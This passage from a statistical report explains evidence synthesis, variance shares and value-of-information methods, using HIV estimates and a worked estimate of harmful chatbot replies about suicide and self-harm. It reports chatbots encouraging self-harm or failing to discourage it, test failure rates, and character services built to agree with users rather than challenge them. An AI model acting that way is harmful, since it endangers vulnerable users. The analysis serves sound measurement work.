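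Giving a source a tenth of its weight means that 100 of its cases count as 10. This widens the interval, but a source that is consistently too high still pulls the estimate upwards. Blocking is more selective. For example, an analyst could use a news-based database to estimate which types of harm are most common among reported incidents, while preventing it from changing the estimated incident rate. The drawback is that the model ignores any information the database contains about the rate. Leaving a source out is the simplest response, but an analyst who drops whichever source disagrees will end up with consistent sources even if the dropped one was right.

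### Two databases on chatbots and self-harm

In their case study on chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harms each matching entry in the AI Incident Database described. A harm was a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The estimated totals were 2 harms for the 2 entries for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 harms for the 12 entries for 2025.

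The OECD monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and entries that summarised many cases left 1 harm for 2024 and 4 for 2025. The first database therefore appears to contain at least 2,500 times as many harms for 2025 as the OECD monitor.

The entries behind the larger figure explain the gap.

| Subject of the 2025 entries in the AI Incident Database | Entries | What a count would measure |
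|---|---|---|
| Individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 6 | People harmed |
| Safety tests | 3 | Harmful replies to testers |
| A psychologists' association's warning about Character.AI | 1 | No specific number of incidents |
| OpenAI's statement on users with signs of suicidal thoughts | 1 | Users at risk |
| A review of chatbot personas that promote harm | 1 | Personas |

The last two entries account for almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. But OpenAI's statement is about people who may need help, whether or not the chatbot answered them badly, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm. A persona is a product feature that could be used in many conversations or none.

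The totals differ because the researchers removed summary entries from the OECD results but kept them in the total for the AI Incident Database, so the databases do not conflict. Counting only individual cases gives 8 in the AI Incident Database (2 and 6) and 4 in the OECD monitor (1 and 3, with 4 harms in the 3 cases). If the databases were independent and equally likely to record a case, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 39 percent of the time. They may also have different reporting probabilities, and if so, their counts need not match. These small counts also do not contradict the much larger estimate that Mengesha and colleagues made from company figures, since most harmful replies never become news.

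A bias term of 2,500 would make the original totals compatible, but it would have no useful meaning. The analyst should instead use each kind of entry for the quantity it measures. The individual cases can help estimate the number of publicly reported harms, OpenAI's statement can help estimate exposure, and the safety tests can help estimate how often chatbots fail under test conditions. Until someone separates the entries this way, 10,014 is not a safe lower limit on the number of harms.

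### When agreement is weak evidence

After cleaning, both databases show an increase between 2024 and 2025. Their agreement would be stronger evidence that reported cases rose if their editors had found the cases independently. Suppose the odds of an increase start even, and one database raises them to three to one. A second, independent database with the same result would raise them to nine to one, but a copy of the first would leave them at three to one. Databases that draw on the same news fall in between.

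OpenAI's statement could create a more misleading kind of agreement. Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure from OpenAI's published share of users with signs of suicidal thoughts, and the AI Incident Database entry probably rests on the same announcement. An estimate derived from the company's figures would agree with one derived from the database entry because both came from OpenAI.

Conflict checks can also miss errors caused by shared assumptions. Suppose three news-based databases each contain 100 incidents, and an analyst assumes that each records 10 percent of all incidents. The estimated total is then 1,000 from every database, so the checks show no conflict. If each database records only 1 percent of incidents, the true total is 10,000 and all three estimates are too low by a factor of ten.

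### England's revised HIV estimates

An established model can contain an error of this kind for years. England's second HIV model uses immune cell counts at diagnosis to estimate incidence, the number of new infections each year, among gay and bisexual men. HIV destroys these cells, so a low count suggests that the infection happened long ago.

Earlier versions assumed that nobody with undiagnosed HIV moved into or out of England, so they treated a man who caught HIV abroad and was diagnosed in England as if he had been infected in England. The new version in the *HIV Action Plan monitoring and evaluation framework* allows for migration, which roughly halved the incidence estimates.

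For 2019, the new estimate is 500 infections, with a 95 percent credible interval of 450 to 570. The old model would have given about 1,000, far outside that interval. A credible interval covers only the uncertainty represented in the model, and more diagnoses or cell counts would not have corrected the old model's assumption about where the infections happened. Comparing the old model with the main prevalence model had not revealed the problem either, because the two agreed.

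The trend changed much less than the level. Both versions show a fall before 2020, and in the new one it is about 50 percent, from 1,010 infections in 2015 to 500 in 2019. If ignoring migration roughly doubles each year's estimate, the error cancels when one year's estimate is divided by another's, just as a constant reporting probability would in AI incident counts.

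## Attributing the uncertainty of an estimate to its inputs

An estimate can pass every conflict check and still be too uncertain to use. The analyst then needs to know which inputs cause the uncertainty, because better data on the others would hardly reduce it.

In simple cases, an analyst can add up the variance that each input contributes. Suppose the analyst has 20 reports of harm from a chatbot and knows the chatbot's exposure to within a factor of 1.5 and the reporting probability to within a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, the reports contribute a variance of 0.05, the exposure 0.04 and the reporting probability 0.31. The reporting probability therefore accounts for 77 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the incident rate.

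An evidence synthesis can have dozens of unknowns linked by many equations, so the inputs' contributions to the uncertainty of an estimate do not simply add up. Jackson and colleagues therefore calculate each input's share of the variance.

### The variance share

Let α be the quantity the analyst wants to estimate and φ one of the inputs. Then

variance share of φ = var(E[α | φ]) ÷ var(α)

Here E[α | φ] is the average value of α when φ has a given value. If this average hardly moves as φ varies over its plausible range, the share is close to 0. If φ alone determines α, the share is 1. The numerator also equals

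var(α) − E[var(α | φ)]

which is the drop in variance to expect from learning φ exactly. It is an expected drop because the analyst does not yet know which value of φ would turn out to be true. Health economists call it the expected value of partial perfect information, and engineers call the share a first-order Sobol' index.

The share refers to the variance, so learning an input narrows an interval by a smaller percentage than its share. Learning an input with a share of 75 percent halves the standard deviation, and learning one with a share of 19 percent reduces it by a tenth.

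Shares also depend on the scale. For the logarithm of the chatbot's incident rate, the reporting probability, the reports and the exposure have shares of 77, 12 and 11 percent, which add up to 100. For the rate itself, assuming log-normal distributions, the shares are 73, 10 and 9 percent, which add up to 92. The remaining 8 percent comes from interaction, because the inputs multiply one another and an error in one therefore changes the rate more when the others make it high.

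Because of interaction, an input that affects the estimate can still have a share of zero. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) examines a model that includes the product of two independent inputs, both with an average of zero. Learning only one of them leaves the expected product at zero, so that input's share is zero, even though learning both gives the product exactly.

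### Computing the share from posterior draws

The computation needs only the simulation that the analyst has already run to obtain the posterior:

1. The simulation produces many sets of values for the unknowns. From each set, the analyst takes the value of φ and the value of α.
2. The analyst plots α against φ and fits a smooth curve through the points. The height of the curve estimates E[α | φ].
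3. For every draw, the analyst reads off the height of the curve at that value of φ, then calculates the variance of these heights.
4. Dividing by the variance of the α values gives the variance share.

The scatter of the points around the curve shows how much uncertainty about α would remain after learning φ. If the α values have a standard deviation of 100 and the scatter has a standard deviation of 60, φ accounts for 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent, of the variance in α.

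The curve has to be flexible because if α is high for both low and high values of φ, a straight line may be flat and give a share of zero. Fitting a curve is much faster than the more obvious method, which is to fix φ at one value, rerun the whole simulation and repeat this for hundreds of values. Jackson and colleagues used 150,000 draws from a single posterior simulation, and the standard errors from fitting the curves were below 1 percent of the estimates.

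Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, provide a free R package, voi, for the calculation. Their example estimates how many strokes a region would avoid each year by halving air pollution from traffic, with a standard deviation of 188 strokes. Learning several inputs at once requires a regression with several predictors, and the result then depends more on the choice of curve. In the example, learning four related inputs would reduce the standard deviation to between 155 and 168 strokes, depending on the regression method. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues advise trying more than one method and say that groups of more than about 15 inputs are still difficult.

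### Which inputs matter in the London HIV model

Three parameters accounted for most of the uncertainty about how diagnosed HIV cases divide between clinic attenders and other men. Two govern the proportion of infections diagnosed, one among attenders and one among non-attenders. The third is the probability that a diagnosed attender was diagnosed that same year. Jackson and colleagues note that direct data on any of the three would be difficult to obtain, so a high share of the variance does not always lead to a useful study.

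For undiagnosed HIV, surveys could help more. The anonymous clinic survey had the most potential to improve the estimate of prevalence among attenders, and the survey at gay venues had the most for non-attenders. But both estimates were already fairly precise in absolute terms, so removing even a large share of their variance may not help much. The number of undiagnosed non-attenders was less certain, with a 95 percent credible interval from 279 to 1,442, so more data from the venue survey could be valuable.

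When Jackson and colleagues dropped the strong priors about untested men and relied on the 85 anonymous tests, the standard deviation of the estimated number of undiagnosed non-attenders rose from 302 to 2,872. The prevalence that the anonymous survey measures accounted for 62 percent of the variance, so learning it exactly would reduce the standard deviation to about 1,770. The remaining uncertainty would persist however many men the survey tested, because the estimate also depends on how many men avoid the clinics and how their odds of infection compare with those of attenders.

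An analyst who cares about several quantities can add them up and calculate shares for the total, but this treats a given drop in variance as equally valuable wherever it occurs. That makes little sense for a prevalence and a number of men, which have different units. For that pair, Jackson and colleagues used the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is the product of the two variances adjusted for the correlation between the quantities. This measure gives equal weight to equal percentage reductions in variance. Perfect information was worth 425 from the anonymous clinic survey and 135 from the venue survey.

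### What a planned dataset would add

No study measures an input perfectly. The value of sample information is the drop in variance to expect from a new dataset of a particular design and size:

value of sample information = var(α) − E[var(α | new data)]

For each posterior draw, the analyst simulates the result that the planned study would produce if that draw were true. For example, a draw with a prevalence of 5 percent would give about 25 positive tests among 500 men. The analyst then again fits a regression curve, this time of α against the simulated results, and the variance of the fitted values is the value of sample information. It cannot exceed the value of learning the measured input exactly.

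Without the strong priors, the total number of undiagnosed men had a standard deviation of 3,280. Another 500 anonymous tests would be expected to reduce it to 2,184, and an unlimited number would reduce it to 1,801. The 500 tests would remove 56 percent of the variance and unlimited tests 70 percent, so 500 tests would achieve four-fifths of the reduction possible from this survey. The two reduced standard deviations are square roots of expected variances, so the average standard deviation after the survey would be somewhat lower.

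With the strong priors, up to 1,000 more anonymous tests would make no noticeable difference to the uncertainty, while adding 1,000 men to the venue survey would reduce the standard deviation from 320 to 279, cutting the variance by about a quarter. Without the strong priors, the larger survey would remove about the same amount of variance, but that would be only about 0.2 percent of the total.

For a single proportion, a formula replaces the simulation. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) derives it for one additional test result, and applying it repeatedly gives

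expected variance after m more cases = current variance × t ÷ (t + m)

where t is the number of cases so far plus 2 for a uniform prior. In the earlier hospital example, two of ten known chatbot incidents were in the database, so t is 12. Another 12 cases would halve the expected variance of the reporting probability, and 108 would reduce it to a tenth.

The variance must fall on average over both possible outcomes, but one of them can still raise it. The standard deviation after the ten hospital cases is 12.0 percentage points. If the next case is in the database, it rises to 12.3 points, because the estimate moves closer to 50 percent, where a proportion is harder to estimate precisely. If the case is missing from the database, the standard deviation falls to 11.3 points.

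### Weighing precision against cost

To choose a sample size, the analyst compares the value of the data with their cost:

net benefit of sampling = λ × value of sample information − cost of the study

The factor λ is the amount the decision-maker would pay to remove one unit of variance. Jackson and colleagues assumed that the decision-maker would pay £5,000 to reduce the standard deviation of the total from 3,271 to 2,771. Each participant in the anonymous survey cost about £17. Without the strong priors, surveying 166 more men, at a cost of about £2,800, gave the highest net benefit.

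At the same prices, testing 500 men would cost £8,500 and bring a benefit of about £9,900, but each test after the first 166 would cost more than the extra precision is worth. The best sample size rises to 315 if the assumed payment is doubled and falls to 81 if it is halved.

Few organisations know how much a smaller variance is worth to them. A decision can give a more natural measure of the value of information, which is then worth something only if it might change what the decision-maker does. In the pollution example, the authorities would adopt a policy if it prevented at least 500 strokes a year. The current estimate is 375, so they would reject it. Learning every input exactly would be worth 31 strokes a year on average, because the true number might exceed 500. Learning the proportion of pollution that comes from traffic would be worth 14, and learning the background level of pollution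 would be worth less than one.

A very uncertain estimate may therefore need no further research if every plausible value would lead to the same decision.

### Correlated inputs and Shapley effects

When inputs are correlated, their variance shares can add up to far more or less than 100 percent. Learning the value of one input also provides information about the others, so the same reduction in variance may count towards several shares. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) warns that the shares are then no longer percentages of the variance.

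Inputs are often correlated in evidence synthesis. The data can link them even if their priors are independent. For example, incident reports identify only the incident rate multiplied by the reporting probability, so posterior draws with a high rate tend to have a low reporting probability. Two exposure figures from the same company announcement may also be wrong in the same direction.

Shapley effects divide the variance so that the parts always add up to 100 percent. They come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the gains of a group among its members. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one after another and records how much variance each one removes when its turn comes. The Shapley effect of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders. If c(u) is the variance share of a group of inputs u, and d is the number of inputs, then

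Shapley effect of φ = sum over all groups u without φ of [ |u|! × (d − |u| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [c(u and φ) − c(u)]

where |u| is the number of inputs in the group. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in u come before φ.

Suppose an estimate is the sum of inputs A and B, B has twice the standard deviation of A, and their correlation is 0.5. Iooss and Prieur's formulas for this kind of model give the following results.

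| Input | Variance removed if learned first | Variance removed if learned second | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 11% | 34% |
| B | 89% | 43% | 66% |
| Sum | 146% | 54% | 100% |

Two inputs have only two possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million. Software can sample some of these orders at random instead of trying them all.

Shapley effects add up to the total variance, but an input's effect does not predict how much variance a study of that input would remove. Input A has an effect of 34 percent, yet learning it would remove 57 percent of the variance if the analyst knew nothing more about B, or 11 percent if the analyst already knew B. Iooss and Prieur acknowledge that Shapley effects do not show exactly which input to learn first or which inputs to fix to reach a target variance. Shapley effects do help identify inputs that the analyst can ignore, since an effect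 close to zero means that an input matters neither directly nor through its correlations. But they can't separate the effect of an interaction from that of a correlation.

An input that does not appear in the model can also have a Shapley effect. If its correlation with the only input that matters is 0.8, its effect is 32 percent of the output's variance. In a model of AI incident rates, the number of Google searches for "deepfake" could have such an effect even if the model left it out, because it might be correlated with the reporting probability. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes a different division of the variance, which gives such an input no share.

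Zero is a sensible answer if the analyst wants to know which parts of the model cause the uncertainty. It would be misleading for planning research, because learning the outside input exactly would remove 64 percent of the variance in this example. The original variance share gives that figure correctly even when inputs are correlated, but it should not then be added to the other shares. If one study would inform several inputs, the analyst can calculate a share for the whole group. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues did this for four parameters that describe how stroke risk rises with pollution, since any study of that relationship would inform all four.

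### The influence of datasets already in use

Variance shares describe what the analyst could still learn about a parameter, not how much an existing dataset contributed to the estimate. A parameter may have a small share because a large dataset already provides a precise estimate of it. To assess that dataset's contribution, the analyst has to remove it and refit the model.

*Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (Parsons, Niu and Bao, 2020) compares a source's observed influence on an estimate with its expected influence. The observed influence is the squared difference between the estimates with and without the source. The expected influence is the average squared difference that the analyst would predict from the rest of the data before seeing the source. A ratio of observed to expected influence well above 1 means that the source moved the estimate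 much further than expected.

They applied the method to estimates of how many people inject drugs in 27 Ukrainian cities. Seven of the eight sources were based on lists of people, such as patients in a treatment programme. If a list has 500 names, and a survey finds that 10 percent of people who inject drugs are on it, the estimated total is 5,000. The model included bias terms because these survey percentages are unreliable.

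HIV tests run by non-governmental organisations had a surprisingly large influence. They pushed the estimates for 2014 and 2015 sharply upwards, an increase the other sources did not support. Two other sources, on substitution therapy and a treatment programme, also seemed surprising until Parsons and colleagues removed the HIV tests. A source can therefore have a high ratio just because it conflicts with a bad one.

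Two sources had almost no influence on the estimated number of drug users in any year. Each covered only one year, so its data mainly helped to estimate that source's bias. Similarly, adding another AI incident database with an unknown reporting probability would probably help to estimate how that database differs from the others, but would hardly improve the estimated incident rate.

### When the model itself is in doubt

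All these calculations assume that the model is correct. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) applies similar methods to medical predictions and notes that researchers still need to study how well the results hold up when the model is wrong.

The London model shows how much the uncertainty of an estimate can depend on one assumption. In the main version, the prevalence of diagnosed HIV among clinic attenders had a median of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Jackson and colleagues then assumed that the clinic records also measure this prevalence directly. In those records, 2.7 percent of attenders already had a diagnosis and 2.4 percent received one during the year, a total of 5.1 percent. This assumption reduced the standard deviation to 0.1 percentage points without any new data.

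The main version left out this assumption because of concerns about inconsistencies between the clinic records and the registers. That version's variance shares could not show how important the assumption was, because it was not one of the inputs.

One remedy is to give a doubtful assumption its own parameter. Suppose an analyst has measured the reporting probability for robotaxi collisions to within a factor of 1.5 and wants to use it for harmful chatbot replies. Instead of assuming that the two probabilities are equal, the analyst can write

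log reporting probability for chatbots = log reporting probability for collisions + difference

and give the difference a prior centred on zero. The share of each input then depends on how large the difference could be.

| 95% range for the difference | Share of the collision figure | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Within a factor of 3 | 12% | 88% |
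| Within a factor of 10 | 3% | 97% |

If the reporting probabilities for robotaxis and the chatbot could differ by a factor of 10, even a perfect study of robotaxis would remove only 3 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the chatbot's reporting probability. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a regional pollution figure for one area. The more the area might differ from the region, the more valuable local data became relative to regional data.

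In a hierarchical model, existing data can help estimate how large such differences are. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues used invented pollution figures for six areas to predict the figure for a seventh. When the six differed widely, the standard deviation of the number of strokes avoided was 669, and learning the true figure for the seventh area would reduce it to 244. When the six were similar, it would fall from 247 to 103. Local data would therefore reduce uncertainty by a larger absolute amount where areas vary more.

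An analyst can also give a dataset or prior of doubtful relevance an unknown weight between 0 and 1. Jackson and colleagues suggest calculating the share of the estimate's variance due to this weight, which would show how much of the uncertainty comes from doubt about the source. The expected gain from resolving such a doubt is called the expected value of model improvement.

An analyst can do this calculation roughly for the two London totals, 804 and 5,149 undiagnosed men, by treating the medians as means. If the analyst considers the versions with and without the strong priors equally likely, learning which is right would remove 46 percent of the variance. If the analyst is 90 percent sure that the version with the strong priors is right, it would remove 59 percent. The choice of version is a major source of uncertainty in both cases, but an estimate from either version alone leaves it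 out.

*Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) divides the gap between a model and reality into two parts. Internal discrepancy comes from simplifications that researchers can test by changing the model and running it again. External discrepancy comes from everything they cannot test this way, including processes they have not thought of, so they have to judge its size. The paper developed this approach for computer simulations, but an analyst of AI incidents could also use it. If a model assumes a constant reporting probability, the analyst could let that probability drift from month to month and see how much the estimated rate changes. The analyst would still have to judge the effect of any unknown route by which incidents enter a database.

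Sometimes an analyst cannot defend any single set of probabilities for the competing models. For such cases, Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, recommends calculating the value of information under every model that the evidence allows and reporting the lowest and highest results. The method concerns choices between actions. Iskandar also calculates the value for someone who follows a cautious rule, such as choosing the action with the best worst-case expected outcome, and this value can exceed the highest of those results.

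A mixture of models can be more uncertain than any model in it, so checking only the individual models can miss the highest uncertainty. In the London example, giving the strong priors a one in five chance of being right produces a standard deviation of about 3,400, higher than with either version alone.

The same approach can show when a research recommendation depends on the model. Another 500 anonymous tests would remove 56 percent of the variance in London's undiagnosed total without the strong priors, but almost none with them. A health service would have to decide how far it trusts those priors before deciding whether to pay for the tests.

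## A worked estimate: harmful chatbot replies about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations in the United States contain a harmful chatbot reply about suicide or self-harm. The estimate has only a few inputs, so an analyst can rebuild it as a small network and calculate how much of the uncertainty comes from each:

at-risk conversations per week = weekly users × share of users at risk

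harmful conversations = at-risk conversations × share of undesired replies × factor for other companies

In an at-risk conversation, the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The conversation is harmful if the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them.

To estimate weekly users, Mengesha and colleagues started from ChatGPT's 140 million users in January 2024. About 18 percent, or 25 million, were in the United States. ChatGPT received about 75 percent of web traffic to the main chatbots, so all chatbots together had about 34 million US users. By December 2025 that total was 243 million.

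They used OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users are at risk each week and counted one conversation per at-risk user per week. With an average of about 51 million users in 2024, this gives 51 million × 0.15% × 52 weeks, or about 4 million at-risk conversations. They also applied OpenAI's share of undesired replies to every other chatbot, so the factor for other companies is 1.

| Period | At-risk conversations | Undesired replies | Harmful conversations |
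|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| All of 2025 | 12.0 million | 33% | 4.0 million |

Only the annual totals and the three percentages come from the paper; the split of 2025 into periods is an approximate reconstruction. By that split, about 80 percent of the harmful conversations in 2025 took place before August, while GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model. The total therefore depends heavily on the 60 percent figure for GPT-4o.

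### What OpenAI measured

The 0.15 percent comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and is the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 850 million weekly users worldwide, that would be about 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but it did not give a share of conversations.

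The definition of an at-risk conversation includes people who have suicidal thoughts but no plan, so 0.15 percent may be too low. False positives inflate the figure, and OpenAI says it has to tolerate some of them to find a useful share of the relevant conversations. If only half of the flagged users were at risk, and the system flagged three-quarters of all at-risk users, the true share would be 0.10 percent. If 90 percent of the flagged users were at risk, but the system flagged only 45 percent of all at-risk users, it would be 0.30 percent. OpenAI published neither error rate, and it warned that its estimates "may change materially".

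The share for 2024 is even less certain. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI at first looked for problems such as fraud and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that the share from October 2025 also applied to the previous year. If the share in 2024 was 0.10 percent, there were 2.7 million at-risk conversations that year and 1.6 million harmful ones, so the number of harmful conversations grew 2.5-fold by 2025 instead of 1.7-fold.

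The shares of undesired replies have a more serious problem, because they come from tests. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the August version of GPT-5 broke OpenAI's rules 23 percent of the time and the October version 9 percent. These figures are close to the 20 and 8 percent in the estimate. But OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". On another difficult OpenAI test, the same two versions failed 12.6 and 6.7 percent of the time.

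A reply can also be undesired without being harmful. OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's rules, so a sympathetic answer that leaves out a helpline could count.

The 60 percent for GPT-4o is hard to reconcile with another result on the same OpenAI page. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 52 percent fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If GPT-5's share was 8 percent, GPT-4o's would be about 17 percent. Using 17 percent instead of 60 gives about 0.7 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Both numbers are much lower than before, but the growth is 2.6-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

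OpenAI's later *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early measurements on live traffic, in which undesired replies in sensitive situations were extremely rare. It gives no rate, and the results have wide error bars because the live tests were small. The addendum also does not make clear whether the replies were rare among sensitive conversations or among all conversations. Sensitive conversations are rare, so the rate could differ by a factor of hundreds between the two readings.

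OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent. This could mean a rise from 60 to 90 percent, which would cut undesired replies by three quarters, or from 40 to 60 percent, which would cut them by a third. The page gives no new estimate of the share of users at risk. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to figures OpenAI released in October 2026. This measures exposure, but not how many conversations concern self-harm.

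### Dividing the uncertainty between the inputs

Nobody has measured how wrong each input could be, so the ranges in the next calculation are illustrative. We assume a 95 percent probability that the number of weekly users is correct to within a factor of 1.25, the share at risk to within a factor of 2, and the share of undesired replies to within a factor of 1.5. Applying OpenAI's share of undesired replies to other companies adds a further uncertainty of a factor of 1.5.

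If the errors are independent, the squared logarithms of the four factors (0.05, 0.48, 0.16 and 0.16) sum to 0.86. The square root is 0.93, which corresponds to a factor of 2.5. The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 therefore has a 95 percent range of 1.6 to 10 million. The share at risk accounts for 56 percent of the variance.

The errors in the two shares may be correlated, because OpenAI measured both. Its system may miss people who show distress only indirectly, which would make the share at risk too low. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six models tested by the company Mpathic generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases. Conversations that OpenAI's system misses may therefore have worse replies than those it finds, which would make the share of undesired replies too low as well.

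The table compares independent errors with a correlation of 0.5 between the two shares. The sums use unrounded figures.

| Input | 95% factor | Variance share, independent | Variance share, correlated | Shapley effect, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.25 | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Share of users at risk | 2 | 56% | 70% | 51% |
| Share of undesired replies | 1.5 | 19% | 50% | 30% |
| Other companies | 1.5 | 19% | 14% | 14% |
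| Sum | | 100% | 139% | 100% |
| Factor for the total | | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The correlation raises the overall uncertainty from a factor of 2.5 to 2.9, because errors in the two shares now tend to go in the same direction. Learning the true share at risk would remove 70 percent of the variance, or only 32 percent if the analyst already knew the share of undesired replies.

The correlation could also be negative. If the system flags many harmless conversations, the estimated share at risk is too high, but the estimated share of undesired replies may be too low because harmless conversations are easy to answer. With a correlation of −0.5, the errors partly cancel and the overall factor falls to 2.1. To choose between these cases, an analyst would need to know what kind of mistakes OpenAI's system makes.

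All these figures treat the test results as accurate to within a factor of 1.5, which is hard to defend after OpenAI's warning. The analyst can add a parameter for the gap between tests and ordinary use:

share of undesired replies in ordinary use = share in tests × gap

Suppose the gap lies between 0.1 and 1 with 95 percent probability, so that ordinary replies may be harmful between a tenth as often and just as often as in the tests. With a log-normal distribution and independent errors, the median for 2025 falls from 4 million to 1.3 million harmful conversations, with a range from 0.3 to 5.5 million. The gap accounts for 61 percent of the variance and the share at risk for 22 percent.

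Adding one doubtful assumption to the model therefore changes which input matters most. The range for the gap is also a guess. The tests overstate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use because they use difficult conversations, but they can also miss some failures. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on an evaluation by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, which found that most of the models tested helped too readily with farewell notes or fiction about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A rule that checks only for a helpline or an expression of concern would miss such cases.

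### Harm per at-risk conversation

The share at risk causes much of the uncertainty about the number of harmful conversations, but none of the uncertainty about harm per at-risk conversation:

harmful conversations ÷ at-risk conversations = share of undesired replies × factor for other companies

Weekly users and the share at risk appear in both the numerator and the denominator of harm per at-risk conversation, so they cancel. If twice as many users are at risk as OpenAI estimates, both numbers double and the ratio stays the same. The ratio also doesn't change if each user at risk has three such conversations a week instead of one. With the original ranges, harm per at-risk conversation in 2025 is 33 percent, to within a factor of 1.8. The number of harmful conversations is known only to within a factor of 2.5.

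The method that Mengesha and colleagues used to classify the trend does not include this cancellation. It simulates harm and exposure in each of the two years, drawing all four quantities independently from log-normal distributions with a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. It calculates the exposure trend and the harm-per-exposure trend from the same exposure draws, which preserves the link between those two trends. But it does not account for the harm estimate being a multiple of the exposure estimate.

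In about 11 percent of draws, 2024 therefore has more harmful conversations than at-risk conversations, which is impossible because every harmful conversation is also an at-risk one.

Independent drawing also makes the trend look less certain than it is. In the simulation, harm per at-risk conversation falls by more than about 5 percent in 82 percent of draws and rises by more than that in 14 percent. To reflect doubt about the direction, the method reduces the total weight for all classified trends to the difference between these two percentages, about 69 percent, and leaves the rest "Unclassifiable". A recalculation gives 59 percent to "Mitigating" (more exposure but less harm per exposure), which agrees with the published 58.6 percent.

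If part of the harm estimate's factor of 2 comes from exposure, that part cancels in the ratio. Harm per at-risk conversation then falls in 91 percent of draws, and the weight for "Mitigating" rises to about 80 percent. If the factor describes only the share of undesired replies, the weight is about 68 percent. Correcting the dependence strengthens the paper's conclusion in both cases.

However, the conclusion depends even more on the figure for GPT-4o. With the clinicians' comparison, the share of undesired replies falls only from 17 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in 2025. The weight for "Mitigating" is then about 20 percent, even with the cancellation, and 70 percent goes to "Unclassifiable". This problem cannot show up in the simulation, which starts from the estimated fall in undesired replies.

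Independent draws are more reasonable for self-driving cars, another case in the paper. Mengesha and colleagues took 537 crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025 from federal reports and estimated the miles separately, at 57 million and 187 million. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and "Mitigating" received a weight of 91 percent. The crash and mileage figures are still not fully separate, because the 2025 mileage estimate relies partly on the robotaxi company Waymo's share of the crash reports. The reporting rules also became less strict in 2025, which could explain part of the fall in the rate.

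### Extending the estimate to other companies and harms

The single factor for other companies could become a hierarchical model, in which each company has its own share of users at risk and its own share of undesired replies. For undesired replies, the model could be

log-odds of an undesired reply in a test = industry average + company effect + test effect

The test effect is necessary because a model's failure rate depends strongly on the test. In December 2025 Anthropic published three results for Claude Opus 4.5, a version of its chatbot, that differed by up to a factor of ten. It replied inappropriately to 1.4 percent of single messages that showed clear risk and in 14 percent of longer conversations. When it had to continue real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly, it failed 9 percent of the time.

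OpenAI's October model also failed 9 percent of the time on one of OpenAI's own tests. When each company uses only its own tests, the data cannot separate the company effect from the test effect, so the equal figures do not show that the two chatbots are equally safe. Tests shared across companies can separate the two effects. Mpathic gave six models the same 300 role plays, written by 50 clinicians, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for safety and helpfulness. Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with dozens of models.

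For a company with no data, the hierarchical model uses the industry average as its estimate, which is less certain the more companies vary. The table shows how precisely an analyst could predict the share of undesired replies at an unmeasured company if the other companies' figures were exact and the variation between companies were known.

| Companies measured | Companies usually within a factor of 1.5 of the average | Companies usually within a factor of 3 |
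|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| All others | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Data from a second company would help, but variation between companies limits how precise the prediction can be, however many are included. With only two companies, the estimate of that variation would also depend mostly on the prior, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation between companies runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the observed value.

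The model also assumes that the companies are similar enough to share an average. That is doubtful for Character.AI and other services where users talk to invented characters. Mengesha and colleagues note that these services are popular with teenagers and that their designers make the characters agree with users rather than challenge them. An analyst could give these services a separate average, but would then have less data for each group.

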